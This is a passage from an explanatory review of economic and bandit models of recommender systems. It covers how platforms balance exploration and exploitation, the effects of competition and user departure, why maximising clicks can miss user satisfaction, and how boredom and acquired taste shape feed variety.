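Ben-Porat and colleagues show that an optimal policy switches category at most once when there are two user types and two content categories, and users leave the first time they skip an item. In their example, 40% of users click on economics with probability 0.5 and on sports with probability 0.4. The other 60% click with probabilities 0.28 and 0.39. The optimal policy shows sports until about the seventh round and then economics, because staying that long is weak evidence that a user prefers economics. But fewer than 1 user in 250 stays long enough to see both categories,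 and the switch adds only about 0.00001 clicks per user.

Because so few users stay long, the platform needs to compare only a small number of policies of the form "one category for h rounds, then the other". That number grows with the logarithm of the number of users, T. Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm treats each complete policy as an arm of a bandit and tries it on successive users, and its regret grows no faster than √T·ln T. Because the algorithm explores across users, early arrivals may get a poor list and later arrivals get a better one, but the exploration doesn't give any individual a more varied feed.

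### When a user can dislike an item and stay

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a single dislike makes a user leave for good. In the previous section's worked example, a familiar topic has a like rate of 0.6 and a new one has a like rate of either 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose that the platform doesn't discount, and that users leave only after a dislike, with some fixed probability.

| Chance of leaving after a dislike | When the platform returns to the familiar topic | Users who prefer the familiar topic and get it back | Users who prefer the new topic but lose it before leaving |
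|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | Dislikes one ahead | 44% | 11% |
| 10% | Dislikes two ahead | 76% | 5% |

If every dislike drives the user away, the familiar topic is worth 1.5 likes and the new one 2.125. The platform shows everyone the new topic from the first round, and those who would prefer the familiar one never see it. If users sometimes stay after a dislike, the platform can act on it, and feeds become personal again. Each feed still settles on one topic if the user stays long enough. Keinan and Ben-Porat acknowledge that their convergence proof does not carry over to users who dislike an item and stay, because the platform's belief can then take many paths.

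The models also assume that tastes are fixed and that users don't get bored, and the gamble on enthusiasts depends heavily on both assumptions. An opera fan who likes 95% of opera items, however many they have already seen, will like 19 in a row on average. If repetition lowered that rate to 90%, the expected number of further likes in a row would fall to 9. A platform that can lose users therefore has a strong reason to vary the feed if they tire of repetition. If tastes drifted, early likes would also become a poor guide to what the user wants later.

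Keinan and Ben-Porat also applied their algorithm to film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, converting average star ratings into probabilities that a user would like a film and comparing computing times. This does not test the assumptions about departure, because they did not observe whether a bad recommendation made anyone leave.

### Competition for a user's attention

Users can also leave for a rival and come back. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compares a monopolist with two platforms that compete for one user's time. A platform can show mass-market content, which every user likes with probability c, or content from one of two niches, such as jazz and folk. Each user likes one niche with probability α, which is higher than c, and the other with probability 1 − α. The platform initially assigns probability λ to the user preferring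 jazz.

If λ is high enough, the platform shows jazz and updates λ after each response. Once λ falls to a threshold, it switches to mass-market content. Responses to that content reveal nothing about the user's niche, so a monopolist never switches back, which is another case of incomplete learning. The myopic algorithm switches when the two kinds of content are equally likely to please, at

λ* = [c − (1 − α)] / (2α − 1).

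The forward-looking algorithm explores, so it has a lower threshold:

λ̂ = λ* / (1 + 2(α − c) / [(2α − 1)(γ − 1)])

Here γ is the positive solution of γ² = 1 + 8rα(1 − α)/(2α − 1)², and r is a continuous-time discount rate. Unlike a higher discount factor δ, a higher r means less patience.

The discount rate r is the platform's own under monopoly but becomes the user's when there is a rival. The user sees what both platforms offer and can switch freely at any moment. If one platform keeps testing jazz on a user who would rather have mass-market content, the user goes to the rival, and the platform gets neither revenue nor data. A platform also has no reason to give up on jazz before the user does, because if both platforms show mass-market content, they split the user's time and each earns c/2, which is less than jazz would bring in. In equilibrium, each platform therefore explores exactly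 as much as the user would choose to.

The effect can be large. The table below applies Cao and colleagues' formulas to a case in which α = 0.8, c = 0.7 and the platform starts out 88% sure that the user prefers jazz. For simplicity, the rival offers only mass-market content. The threshold would be the same if the rival also explored.

| | Threshold | Jazz lovers who end up with mass-market content |
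|---|---|---|
| Monopolist with r = 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Competing platform, user with r = 5 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Competing platform, user with r = 10 | 0.78 | 49% |
| Myopic algorithm | 0.83 | 68% |

In every row, the 12% of users who prefer folk never see it. The platform's belief that they prefer jazz falls only to the threshold, after which the platform learns nothing more.

*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* shows that, in its model, competing platforms exploit more than a monopolist only if users are less patient than platforms. If users are more patient, competition increases exploration. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science* states the first result without its condition. Cao and colleagues support their assumption that users are impatient with figures on short attention spans, such as a 7% drop in purchases when a shopping page loads 100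 milliseconds more slowly. This evidence shows that people dislike waiting, but not how they weigh a worse feed today against a better one next month.

Competition affects individual diversity mainly by changing how long the trial of a niche lasts and what follows it. A monopolist's user still ends up with one kind of content, whereas someone who uses two platforms can move between their niche offerings for a while. Shorter trials increase mass-market viewing across all users, which lowers aggregate diversity. Cao and colleagues predict that platforms such as TikTok will recommend more mainstream content as competitors enter their market, but they do not test this.

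### When better algorithms hurt users or platforms

Cao and colleagues conclude that users always benefit when competing platforms upgrade from a myopic to a forward-looking algorithm, because competition forces the new algorithm to weigh present against future benefits as the user would. A monopolist's upgrade can hurt users who are impatient enough, because the new algorithm experiments on them for longer than they would like.

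Their formulas imply that this harm is limited to users whose tastes the platform is rather unsure about. If the monopolist in the table instead has a starting belief of 0.7, the myopic algorithm shows mass-market content, which the user likes 70% of the time. The forward-looking one shows jazz, which the user initially likes only 62% of the time on average. A user as patient as the platform gains slightly from the switch to the forward-looking algorithm, but a user with a discount rate above about 1.35 loses. If the starting belief is above the myopic threshold of 0.83, both algorithms begin with jazz. The forward-looking one gives it a longer trial, and its expected like rate is never lower than the myopic one's, so even a very impatient user doesn't lose on average.

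Upgrading from a myopic to a forward-looking algorithm can also be a prisoner's dilemma for the platforms. Cao and colleagues simulated the payoffs, excluding the cost of upgrading. With a user discount rate of 1, each platform earns 2.99 if both are myopic and 3.57 if both are forward-looking. If only one upgrades, it earns 5.87 and its rival earns 0.97. When the upgrade costs between 0.58 and 2.60, each platform does better by upgrading whatever the other does, yet after subtracting that cost, both earn less than if neither had upgraded. With a user discount rate of 1,000, this range shrinks to between 0.23 and 0.77, because a forward-looking algorithm helps less when users are impatient.

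The dilemma is good for users. In these simulations, the platforms' starting belief is exactly at the myopic threshold, so two myopic platforms would show only mass-market content. Users get to try niche content only because the platforms spend money that they would jointly prefer to save.

### Users who visit only once

Exploration can disappear altogether if users won't benefit from what a platform learns. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two platforms that learn which option is best for users in general from a stream of people who each visit once. These visitors risk getting a worse option when a platform experiments, and they don't return to benefit from the results. If visitors always choose the platform with the higher expected quality, the greedy algorithm is each platform's best strategy whatever its rival does. In simulations where visitors judge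 platforms by recent reputation, the greedy algorithm often wins too, though not always. A platform that explores can lose reputation, then visitors, and then the data it needs to catch up.

A small share of visitors who choose at random changes this outcome. They supply an exploring platform with data even while its quality is lower. If its algorithm is sufficiently better, the platform then wins all the other visitors after an initial learning phase. Entering the market first similarly gives a platform an incentive to choose an algorithm that explores more, while a late entrant often does best with the greedy one. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues conclude that exploration is strongest at intermediate levels of competition. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) notes that their analysis centres on the platforms' regret, and instead examines how well competing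 algorithms serve users' utility.

In Cao and colleagues' model, competing platforms still explore because the user keeps coming back and so benefits later from what a platform learns now. The platforms stop exploring only when the user gives no weight to the future.

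## Maximising clicks when clicks measure satisfaction poorly

In the models so far, a like was worth as much to the platform as to the user, but real clicks don't measure how much someone enjoyed an item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) works out how far a platform that maximises clicks can fall short on user utility, and how little it would have to give up to do better.

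In each round of the model, the platform shows a user two items. The user picks one or does something else (the outside option), which has a value of zero. Popular content has the same positive value for everyone, and the platform knows that value. Niche content, such as silent films, has a value of (1 − p)/p for a small fraction p of users and −1 for the rest, so its average value is zero whatever p is. The platform knows p but not which users like niche content.

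Random noise, fresh in every round, shifts the value of each option, and the user picks whichever then has the highest value. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the standard logit formula for choice:

P(user picks item i) = e^(U_i) / (1 + e^(U_1) + e^(U_2))

where U_i is the item's value before noise and the 1 stands for the outside option. The two objectives are

Engagement = E[ Σ δ^t · 1{C_t ≠ ∅} ]

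Utility = E[ Σ δ^t · (U_(C_t) + ε_(C_t, t)) ]

where C_t is the user's choice in round t, ∅ is the outside option and ε is the noise. Engagement counts whether the user picked anything, and utility counts how much they valued what they picked.

### Why engagement saturates

Under logit choice, the expected utility of a single page is V = ln(1 + e^(U_1) + e^(U_2)), and the probability of a click is 1 − e^(−V). Clicks therefore rise with utility but cannot exceed one per page. The table shows the effect when popular content has a value of 1 and niche content has a value of 999 to the one user in 1,000 who loves it.

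| Page | Other users: click rate | Other users: utility | Niche lovers: click rate | Niche lovers: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84.5% | 1.86 | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| One of each | 75.5% | 1.41 | almost 100% | 999 |
| Two niche items | 42.4% | 0.55 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

A niche lover already clicks on 84.5% of pages that have only popular items, so showing them items they love adds at most 0.155 clicks per page. This multiplies their utility by more than 500, but a click counts the same whether they love an item or merely like it.

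If the platform knows a user's tastes, the page with the highest click rate also gives that user the highest utility. Maximising clicks conflicts with maximising utility only because the platform has to choose a page before it knows the user's tastes. Niche content has a small chance of giving the user a huge gain in utility, but almost none of that gain shows up in clicks.

### When never showing niche content maximises clicks

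The always-popular policy (APP) fills every page with popular items. Besbes and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for any fixed discount factor δ, APP is the only policy that maximises engagement when p is small enough.

The first time the platform shows a page with a niche item, it loses about 0.089 expected clicks from each user who isn't a niche lover. Finding a niche lover gains at most 0.155 clicks per page, or 0.155/(1 − δ) in total, so the expected gain is at most 0.155p/(1 − δ). As p falls towards zero, the expected gain vanishes, but the loss from each user who isn't a niche lover stays the same.

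How small p has to be depends on the platform's patience, δ. When popular content has a value of 1, the formulas imply that a click-maximising platform never shows niche content if niche lovers are rarer than about 1 in 17 at δ = 0.9, 1 in 160 at δ = 0.99 and 1 in 1,600 at δ = 0.999. Above these thresholds, the platform tries niche content because the extra clicks from niche lovers outweigh the clicks lost by trying it.

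Here the platform stops exploring, or never starts, at a point that can be badly wrong for the average user, whereas the incomplete learning in earlier sections ended at a point that was also right for that user.

### Trying niche content alongside popular content

Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative called PEAR, for Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations. It works as follows.

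1. The platform shows one popular item and one niche item.
2. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that this user is a niche lover.
3. It adapts the page to that probability. A user who passes over the niche item gets popular content, and a user who keeps picking it goes on seeing niche content.

When p is small, a single choice can show whether a user is a niche lover. Someone who values niche content at 999 almost always picks it, so a user who picks the popular item or neither is almost certainly not a niche lover. Other users pick the niche item on about 9% of mixed pages because of the noise, so they see 1.1 mixed pages on average before the platform drops niche content.

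When popular content has a value of 1 and p is close to zero, the model's formulas give the following results.

| Discount factor | Engagement lost compared with APP | Utility gained compared with APP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 40.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 51.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.12% | 53.4% |

At δ = 0 only the first page counts, so the platform loses engagement by showing a mixed page and has no later pages on which to recover it. At δ = 0.99, the same 1.1 mixed pages are a tiny part of a long relationship with the user. Besbes and colleagues prove in their second theorem that PEAR is close to optimal for both engagement and utility when δ is sufficiently high.

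A more patient platform loses fewer clicks by using PEAR. But however patient the platform is, PEAR still loses clicks when p is low enough, and a platform that cares only about clicks will then reject it. Even a 0.12% loss may matter to a large company, since it is about a fifth of the 0.62% rise in plays that Aridor and colleagues measured at Netflix from roughly two months of improvements to its algorithm.

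### What the second slot contributes

The second slot matters because a platform with only one slot must remove the popular item to test the niche one. The click rate of users who aren't niche lovers then falls from 73% to 27%, a relative loss of 63% on that page. The loss is 10.6% with two slots, 4.2% with three and 0.3% with ten.

The user's choice is also more informative on a mixed page. Picking a niche item over a popular one multiplies the odds that the user is a niche lover by 11, because the user has turned down something most people like. Picking a niche item that is alone on the page multiplies those odds by only 3.7. At δ = 0.99, exploring reduces engagement over the whole relationship by 0.86% with one slot and 0.12% with two.

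Extra slots therefore encourage exploration even on a platform that maximises only clicks. At δ = 0.99, such a platform with one slot tries niche content if more than about 1 in 44 users love it. The threshold falls to 1 in 160 with two slots and about 1 in 1,100 with ten.

Most users still do not get a lasting variety of content. Under PEAR, almost everyone ends up with a page of popular items, as they do under APP, but PEAR users have first had a chance to show whether they wanted something else.

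### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 53.4% average gain comes entirely from the niche lovers. If one user in 1,000 is a niche lover and δ is 0.99, the other 999 each lose about 0.3% of their utility under PEAR. The average rises by half only because the model assumes that niche content is worth more to niche lovers when there are fewer of them. If it were worth 10 to them instead of 999, the average gain would be about 0.2%. The theorem about engagement holds without such large values, because they barely affect clicks, but the size of the loss in utility depends heavily on them.

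The theorems also assume that the platform knows the possible values of niche content and how common each one is. Besbes and colleagues relax this assumption in simulations where the platform doesn't know the values, which follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a long upper tail. Users then range from those who dislike niche content, through many who mildly like it, to a few who love it. PEAR's Bayesian calculation can't be done without this knowledge, so they use a simpler policy called DICE (diverse-then-customised). It shows everyone a mix of popular and niche items for a fixed number of rounds, then uses each person's choices to decide which kind suits them. They run it for values of the tail parameter ξ from 0.25 to 0.999, and conclude that a platform can still raise utility without measuring it and without a substantial loss of engagement.

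The possible gain varies widely over that range. If niche content has an average value of zero and is never worth less than −1, a platform that knew everyone's tastes could improve on APP's utility by about 11% at ξ = 0.25, 17% at ξ = 0.5 and 51% at ξ = 0.99. Gains of around 50% require a distribution almost as extreme as the two-value one in the theorems, in which nearly everyone is indifferent to niche content or dislikes it and a few people love it.

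A model with only two types of content may understate the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 separate niches, each loved by a different random 1 in 1,000 users. About 63% of users then love at least one niche. But a click-maximising platform with two slots and δ = 0.99 tests none of them, because each test on its own loses more clicks than it gains. If data on other users, combined with someone's history, raise the estimated chance that they love silent films from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the test gains more clicks than it loses. Better prediction can therefore move a click-maximising platform away from popular content, which is consistent with the shift in plays away from the most popular titles in Aridor and colleagues' experiment.

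In the model, tastes never change, apart from the noise. A single test can therefore permanently settle whether a user likes a type of content, and the model leaves out users who might come to enjoy silent films after seeing a few.

### Varied pages for users who pick only one item

Pages with several slots can also produce variety without any learning. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) models a single page of n items. The user wants exactly one type of item on this occasion, and the platform knows only how likely the user is to want each type. Items of any other type are worth nothing to the user. The user consumes the k best items on the page, and the platform chooses the page that maximises the expected total value of those k items.

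Their leading example comes from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck. A user watches romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. Suppose the page has ten slots and any film of the right genre has a 50% chance of suiting the user.

| Page | Expected number of suitable films | Chance that at least one suits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 3.5 | 69.9% |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 2.9 | 95.7% |
| 6 romance, 4 action | 2.7 | 97.0% |
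| 5 romance, 5 action | 2.5 | 96.9% |

Every romance film has a 35% chance of suiting the user and every action film has a 15% chance, so a platform that maximises the sum of the films' individual scores fills the page with romance. But a user with time for one film needs only one that suits them. The tenth romance film helps only if the user wants romance and none of the other nine suits them, which has a probability of about 0.001, and even then the tenth may not suit them either. An action film in its place has a 15% chance of being the only film on the page that suits the user.

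Peng and colleagues prove that, for fixed k and a long page, each type's share of slots is proportional to w^γ, where w is the probability that the user wants that type and γ depends on how the values of items vary. For yes-or-no satisfaction, as in the example, γ is 0 and all types eventually get equal space. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, γ is ½ and the split is about 60 to 40. If values are exponentially distributed, γ is 1 and the page matches the user's own 70 to 30 split, a standard that Steck proposed and called calibration. If values are heavy-tailed, γ exceeds 1 and the page is less varied than that, because one more romance film might be outstanding. If the user consumes everything on the page, the best page in all these cases is entirely romance.

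The best page can give the most space to the type of item that is least likely to satisfy the people who want it. Peng and colleagues point out that grocers stock far more kinds of ice cream than of milk, although more shoppers want milk. People are pickier about ice cream. If 90% of milks would satisfy someone who wants milk, but only 20% of ice creams would satisfy someone who wants ice cream, their formula gives about ten ice creams for every milk. A feed should similarly give more slots to topics on which people are hard to please.

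### Why clicks favour variety in one model and sameness in the other

In the example with ten films, the chance that at least one suits the user is close to what a platform measures as a click, and maximising that chance produces a varied page. But Besbes and colleagues find that maximising clicks produces a page with no variety. The results differ for two main reasons.

Maximising clicks serves people much better if they would otherwise click on nothing than if they would settle for second best. In Peng and colleagues' model, someone in the mood for action gets nothing from a page of romance, so the platform loses the click. In Besbes and colleagues' model, niche lovers like popular content as much as everyone else does, and the platform gets most of their clicks without serving them well. If popular content were instead worth −1 to niche lovers, the threshold for trying niche content with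 two slots and δ = 0.99 would fall from 1 in 160 to about 1 in 590.

The other reason is that the two papers take different limits. Besbes and colleagues fix the page at two items and let the minority shrink. Peng and colleagues fix the size of the minority and let the page grow, so it eventually has room for everyone's tastes. In the film example, an action film gets the tenth slot once about 1 user in 500 wants action.

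The problem also lies in a different part of the system in each paper. Adding up the predicted clicks on individual items makes a page uniform because it ignores that the user will pick only one, and a platform can correct this while still maximising clicks. Counting every click as one, however much the user enjoyed the item, is a flaw in the measure itself, so a platform can't fix it by changing how it calculates clicks.

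The variety in Peng and colleagues' model may also last longer than PEAR's, which disappears as soon as the platform has learned the user's type. In their model, if the user's mood changes from one evening to the next, the platform never learns what they want on a given evening, so the page stays mixed however long they remain on the platform. But most of Peng and colleagues' results hold only for long pages, and they assume that users want a single type at a time.

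### How well clicks measure satisfaction in practice

Surveys suggest that engagement is a weak but not worthless measure of what users want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about two sets of tweets, those the platform's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and the latest ones from accounts they followed. For each set, users said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They preferred the algorithm's picks by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

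Some kinds of engagement are more misleading than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values that 715 American users of X reported with the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30) and slightly negatively with those in posts the algorithm amplified (−0.15), although a replication found a small positive correlation with amplified posts for Republicans. Favourites and reposts correlated positively with users' values. Replies correlated less positively overall, and slightly negatively among Democrats.

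*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a study of a video platform, is more favourable to behavioural measures. Users' answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" correlated strongly with their behaviour, but behaviour alone could not establish the absolute level of satisfaction. This is roughly what one would expect if engagement saturates. The Twitter and X findings fit Besbes and colleagues' model less well, because users in the model always pick what they value most at that moment and so never click on something they would rather not have seen.

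Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. Their user has an impulsive side that carries on to the next item without thinking, and a considered side that decides whenever the impulsive side isn't tempted. If m is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive side, then for anyone who uses the platform at all

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

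Engagement = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

where v is the value of an item to the considered side, W is the value of doing something else instead, and q is the chance that the considered side still wants more after each item. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a user whom nothing tempts consumes 2 items and gains 4 units of utility. At m = 0.75 they consume 5 items and gain 1 unit. Above m = 0.8 they would be better off not visiting, and they quit.

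More engagement can therefore mean less utility even when the platform knows the user perfectly, which cannot happen in Besbes and colleagues' model. Adding variety doesn't reliably fix this. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a feed drawn at random from several sources is as tempting as those sources are on average, so a mixture of celebrity gossip, pranks and arguments can be as hard to stop viewing as any one of them.

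## Boredom and acquired taste

The basic model assumes that people never get bored. If they do, even a myopic platform has a reason to vary the feed. The amount of variety depends on whether people need only a break from a category to enjoy it, or also need repeated exposure to acquire a taste for it.

### Satiation and recovery

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model satiation, a temporary fall in someone's enjoyment of a category after they have recently consumed it. Each category has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

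s_next = γ(s + u)

reward = b − λs

Here u is 1 if the platform has just shown the category and 0 if it hasn't. The number γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round. The category's base appeal is b, and λ sets how much satiation reduces the reward. The model has a single reward, so engagement and utility are the same.

Suppose γ is 0.5, λ is 0.3 and the user's favourite category has a base appeal of 1.0. If the platform shows that category in every round, satiation approaches γ/(1 − γ) = 1, and the reward falls from 1.0 to 0.85, then to 0.775, and then towards 0.7. If the platform stops showing it, satiation halves each round and the reward rises back towards 1.0.

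Leqi and colleagues prove that if all categories have the same b, γ and λ, the myopic policy shows them in a fixed rotation, and no other schedule gives a higher total reward over any number of rounds. They write the loss from boredom as a sum over pairs of showings of the same category. A pair k rounds apart reduces the total reward by λγ^k, which shrinks as k grows. Since all categories have the same base appeal, spreading out each one's showings can only help, and a rotation does this as well as possible. The platform can follow the rotation without knowing γ or λ.

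With boredom, the myopic policy avoids repeating a category, because the one the user has just seen is always the least attractive to show next. In the basic model, the same policy picks one category and repeats it for ever.

### How appealing a second category has to be

Real categories differ in appeal, so suppose the second category has a base appeal of 0.8. If the platform alternates between the two, each has a satiation level of γ²/(1 − γ²) = 1/3 when its turn comes, which lowers its appeal by 0.1. The favourite then yields 0.9 and the other 0.7, an average of 0.8 a round. Repeating the favourite yields 0.7, so the platform gains from alternating even though it spends half its rounds on something the user likes less.

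A weaker category can also earn a place. Suppose the platform has been repeating the favourite and replaces one showing with the second category.

- It gains b₂, because the second category is fully rested.
- It loses the bored user's reward from the favourite, b₁ − λγ/(1 − γ).
- The missed showing makes the favourite fresher afterwards, by λγ in the next round, λγ² in the round after that, and so on. This adds λγ/(1 − γ) in total.

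The swap therefore raises the long-run average if

b₂ > b₁ − 2λγ/(1 − γ).

In the example, the bar is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Below it, the best schedule never includes the second category.

The myopic policy leaves out the favourite's later recovery, so its bar is b₁ − λγ/(1 − γ), or 0.7. For a platform with a discount factor of 0.9, the bar falls in between, at about 0.45. The next table compares the myopic policy with the best repeating schedule.

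| Appeal of second category | How often the myopic policy shows it | Average reward | How often the best schedule shows it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 round in 3 | 0.805 | 2 rounds in 5 | 0.806 |
| 0.6 | Never | 0.700 | 1 round in 4 | 0.740 |
| 0.3 | Never | 0.700 | Never | 0.700 |

When the two categories are close in appeal, the myopic policy loses almost nothing. It fails in the middle range, between 0.4 and 0.7, where the second category would be useful mainly as a break from the favourite.

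The bar rises quickly as more categories join the rotation. If n categories with a base appeal of b are already rotating, a platform that occasionally slots in a newcomer raises its long-run average only if the newcomer's appeal exceeds

b − λγⁿ/(1 − γⁿ) − λn(1 − γ)γⁿ/(1 − γⁿ)².

The first amount subtracted is the boredom that remains under the rotation. The second is the benefit of moving earlier and later showings of each category one round further apart.

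| Categories in rotation, each with appeal 1.0 | Average reward, which is also the myopic policy's bar | Bar for the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

With four favourites in rotation, the user is hardly ever bored, so a fifth category is worth adding only if it is nearly as good as those four. If boredom took longer to wear off, more categories would be worth including. But boredom of this kind gives a platform a reason to rotate through a handful of categories it already knows the user likes, and little reason to go beyond them.

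### Why planning for boredom is hard

Finding the best schedule is easy when categories are identical but can be extremely hard when they differ. *Recharging Bandits* (Kleinberg and Immorlica, 2018) describes a model in which a category's expected reward depends only on how long ago the platform last showed it. The reward rises with that time, but by less and less. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022) note in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* that when rewards recover this way, finding the best schedule is NP-hard even if the platform knows exactly how they recover, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

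*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) proves that planning is also NP-hard in a more flexible model. In this model, a category's reward depends on how many rounds in a row the platform has shown it or, if it is out of the feed, how many rounds it has been absent. The model can represent boredom that grows with each repetition, and categories that people want at regular intervals.

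The myopic policy's performance depends on how categories recover. Under the assumptions of *Recharging Bandits*, it earns at least half as much as the best schedule. In Laforgue and colleagues' model, it can do arbitrarily badly. Their example has one category that earns 1 after any break but almost nothing when repeated, and another that always earns 0. The myopic policy keeps repeating the first category because even its reduced reward is above 0. The best policy alternates between the two and earns 0.5 a round, because showing the second category gives the user a rest from the first.

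Approximate planning may be good enough in practice. Leqi and colleagues took 1,610 seconds to find the best 30-round schedule for five categories with different properties, but planning up to 15 rounds at a time took under two seconds and earned a similar total reward. Laforgue and colleagues prove that a feed can repeat a single block of d recommendations forever and lose at most (K + 2)/d per round compared with the best schedule, where K is the number of categories and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ten categories and a block of 240 recommendations, the loss is at most 0.05 per round.

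### Boredom and untested topics

Boredom sometimes leads a platform to try a new topic. In the earlier worked example, a familiar topic had a like rate of 0.6 and a new topic had an expected rate of 0.5, so the myopic policy never tried the new one. If the user tires of the familiar topic, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.15, its like rate falls to 0.525 in the second round and would fall to about 0.49 in the third, so the myopic policy tries the new topic instead.

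But if the user dislikes that first item, the expected rate for the new topic falls to 0.32. The familiar topic's rate never drops below 0.45, however often the platform repeats it, so the platform never shows the new topic again. This happens to a fifth of the users who would have preferred the new topic. A platform that maximised the long-run average would use a threshold of 0.3 and would try the topic again. Boredom can therefore start exploration that would otherwise never happen, but it does not ensure that the exploration continues for long enough.

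The platform also has to learn how quickly people get bored. Leqi and colleagues' main algorithm shows each category many times in a row, measures how fast the reward falls, and then plans a schedule from its estimates. With five categories and 1,000 rounds, it spends roughly the first 100 rounds exploring, showing each category about 20 times in succession. Users would see this exploration as a series of very repetitive feeds.

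Leqi and colleagues treat satiation as separate for each category, which they point out is unrealistic. Someone who is sick of pizza from one restaurant will probably avoid pizza from another. If boredom spreads between similar categories, alternating between football and rugby gives less relief than alternating between football and cooking, so the platform has more reason to include something quite different.

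Full recovery is another strong assumption. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of repeated listening to music, describes earlier work in which people use a new item for a while, grow tired of it and eventually discard it. If people discard songs permanently, a platform needs a steady supply of new ones, but these could all come from the same genre.

In some settings boredom may be too weak to matter. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an experiment with articles, found that users clicked more on redundant and less diverse articles, whether an algorithm or social cues shaped what they saw. This suggests that a platform that counts clicks may see little evidence of boredom. It doesn't rule boredom out, since people who love football will click on football articles more than on other articles even when they are slightly tired of them.

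### Tastes that take time to develop

Satiation models assume that people enjoy a category most when it is fresh, but many people find opera, jazz or hip-hop difficult at first and come to love it later. The economist Samsun Knight published a model of such acquired tastes in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains that the model extends an older economic idea, consumption capital, in which experience of a good makes people enjoy it more. In Knight's version, enjoyment follows an inverted U, rising with familiarity up to a point and then falling as the style becomes stale.

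*Discovery Dynamics* traces this curve to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne and cites a review that examined it across more than 100 years of research on musical preference. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) also models musical taste as learned, with each encounter changing what listeners prefer. The next section covers models in which interest can grow with exposure without ever declining.

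When enjoyment follows an inverted U, rising with exposure and then falling, clicks are hard to interpret because they depend on both a song's quality and the listener's familiarity with its genre. Low engagement, for example, might mean that the song is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of the genre.

A much simpler model than Knight's, with invented numbers, shows what this does to a feed. Let F be a user's familiarity with a genre, from 0 to 1. It moves gradually towards the share of the feed that the genre occupies. A user with familiarity F enjoys an item from that genre by

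E(F) = 3F − 2.5F².

Enjoyment is 0 for an unknown genre, peaks at 0.9 when F is 0.6 and falls to 0.5 when the user has heard nothing else for years.

Suppose there are two genres, pop and jazz, and this curve applies to both. A feed split equally between them gives an average enjoyment of 0.875, the highest possible. But the myopic policy can't maintain that balance. If familiarity with pop is slightly higher, pop is slightly more enjoyable, so the platform shows more pop. When F_pop + F_jazz = 1, the gap in enjoyment is

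E(F_pop) − E(F_jazz) = 0.5(F_pop − F_jazz),

which grows as the two drift apart. The feed ends up entirely pop, with an enjoyment of 0.5.

The 0.5 in that formula is the enjoyment of a completely stale genre minus that of a completely unfamiliar one. If people enjoyed overplayed pop less than unfamiliar jazz, the difference would be negative, and the myopic policy would keep switching between the two and stay near the equal split. So acquired taste keeps a myopic platform on one genre only if users still enjoy the stale favourite more than the unfamiliar alternative. In the satiation model, by contrast, a category regains its full appeal while it is out of the feed, so two equally appealing categories always rotate.

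### Tests that end too early

Knight identifies two separate mistakes a platform can make, one of which is judging content over too short a period. Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, but people may take years to develop a taste for a genre. Even a platform that understands familiarity perfectly will explore too little if it looks only a few months ahead.

To illustrate the timing, suppose a user has heard only pop for years, and familiarity moves half the remaining distance towards its new level each year. The platform now tests a feed that is half pop and half jazz.

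| Time since the change | Enjoyment of the mixed feed | Enjoyment of the pop feed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 months | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 months | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Eventually | 0.875 | 0.50 |

The mixed feed overtakes the pop feed after about four and a half months, and takes almost ten months to make up for its early losses. Although its measurements would be correct, a three-month test would end too soon and lead the platform to reject a feed that would eventually be 75% more enjoyable.

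Some platforms look further ahead than the next click. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports that Spotify researchers have tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether someone will continue with a newly discovered podcast over two months. Two months is probably long enough to find out whether a listener likes a podcast, but it would be too short in the example above, and far too short if tastes take a decade to form.

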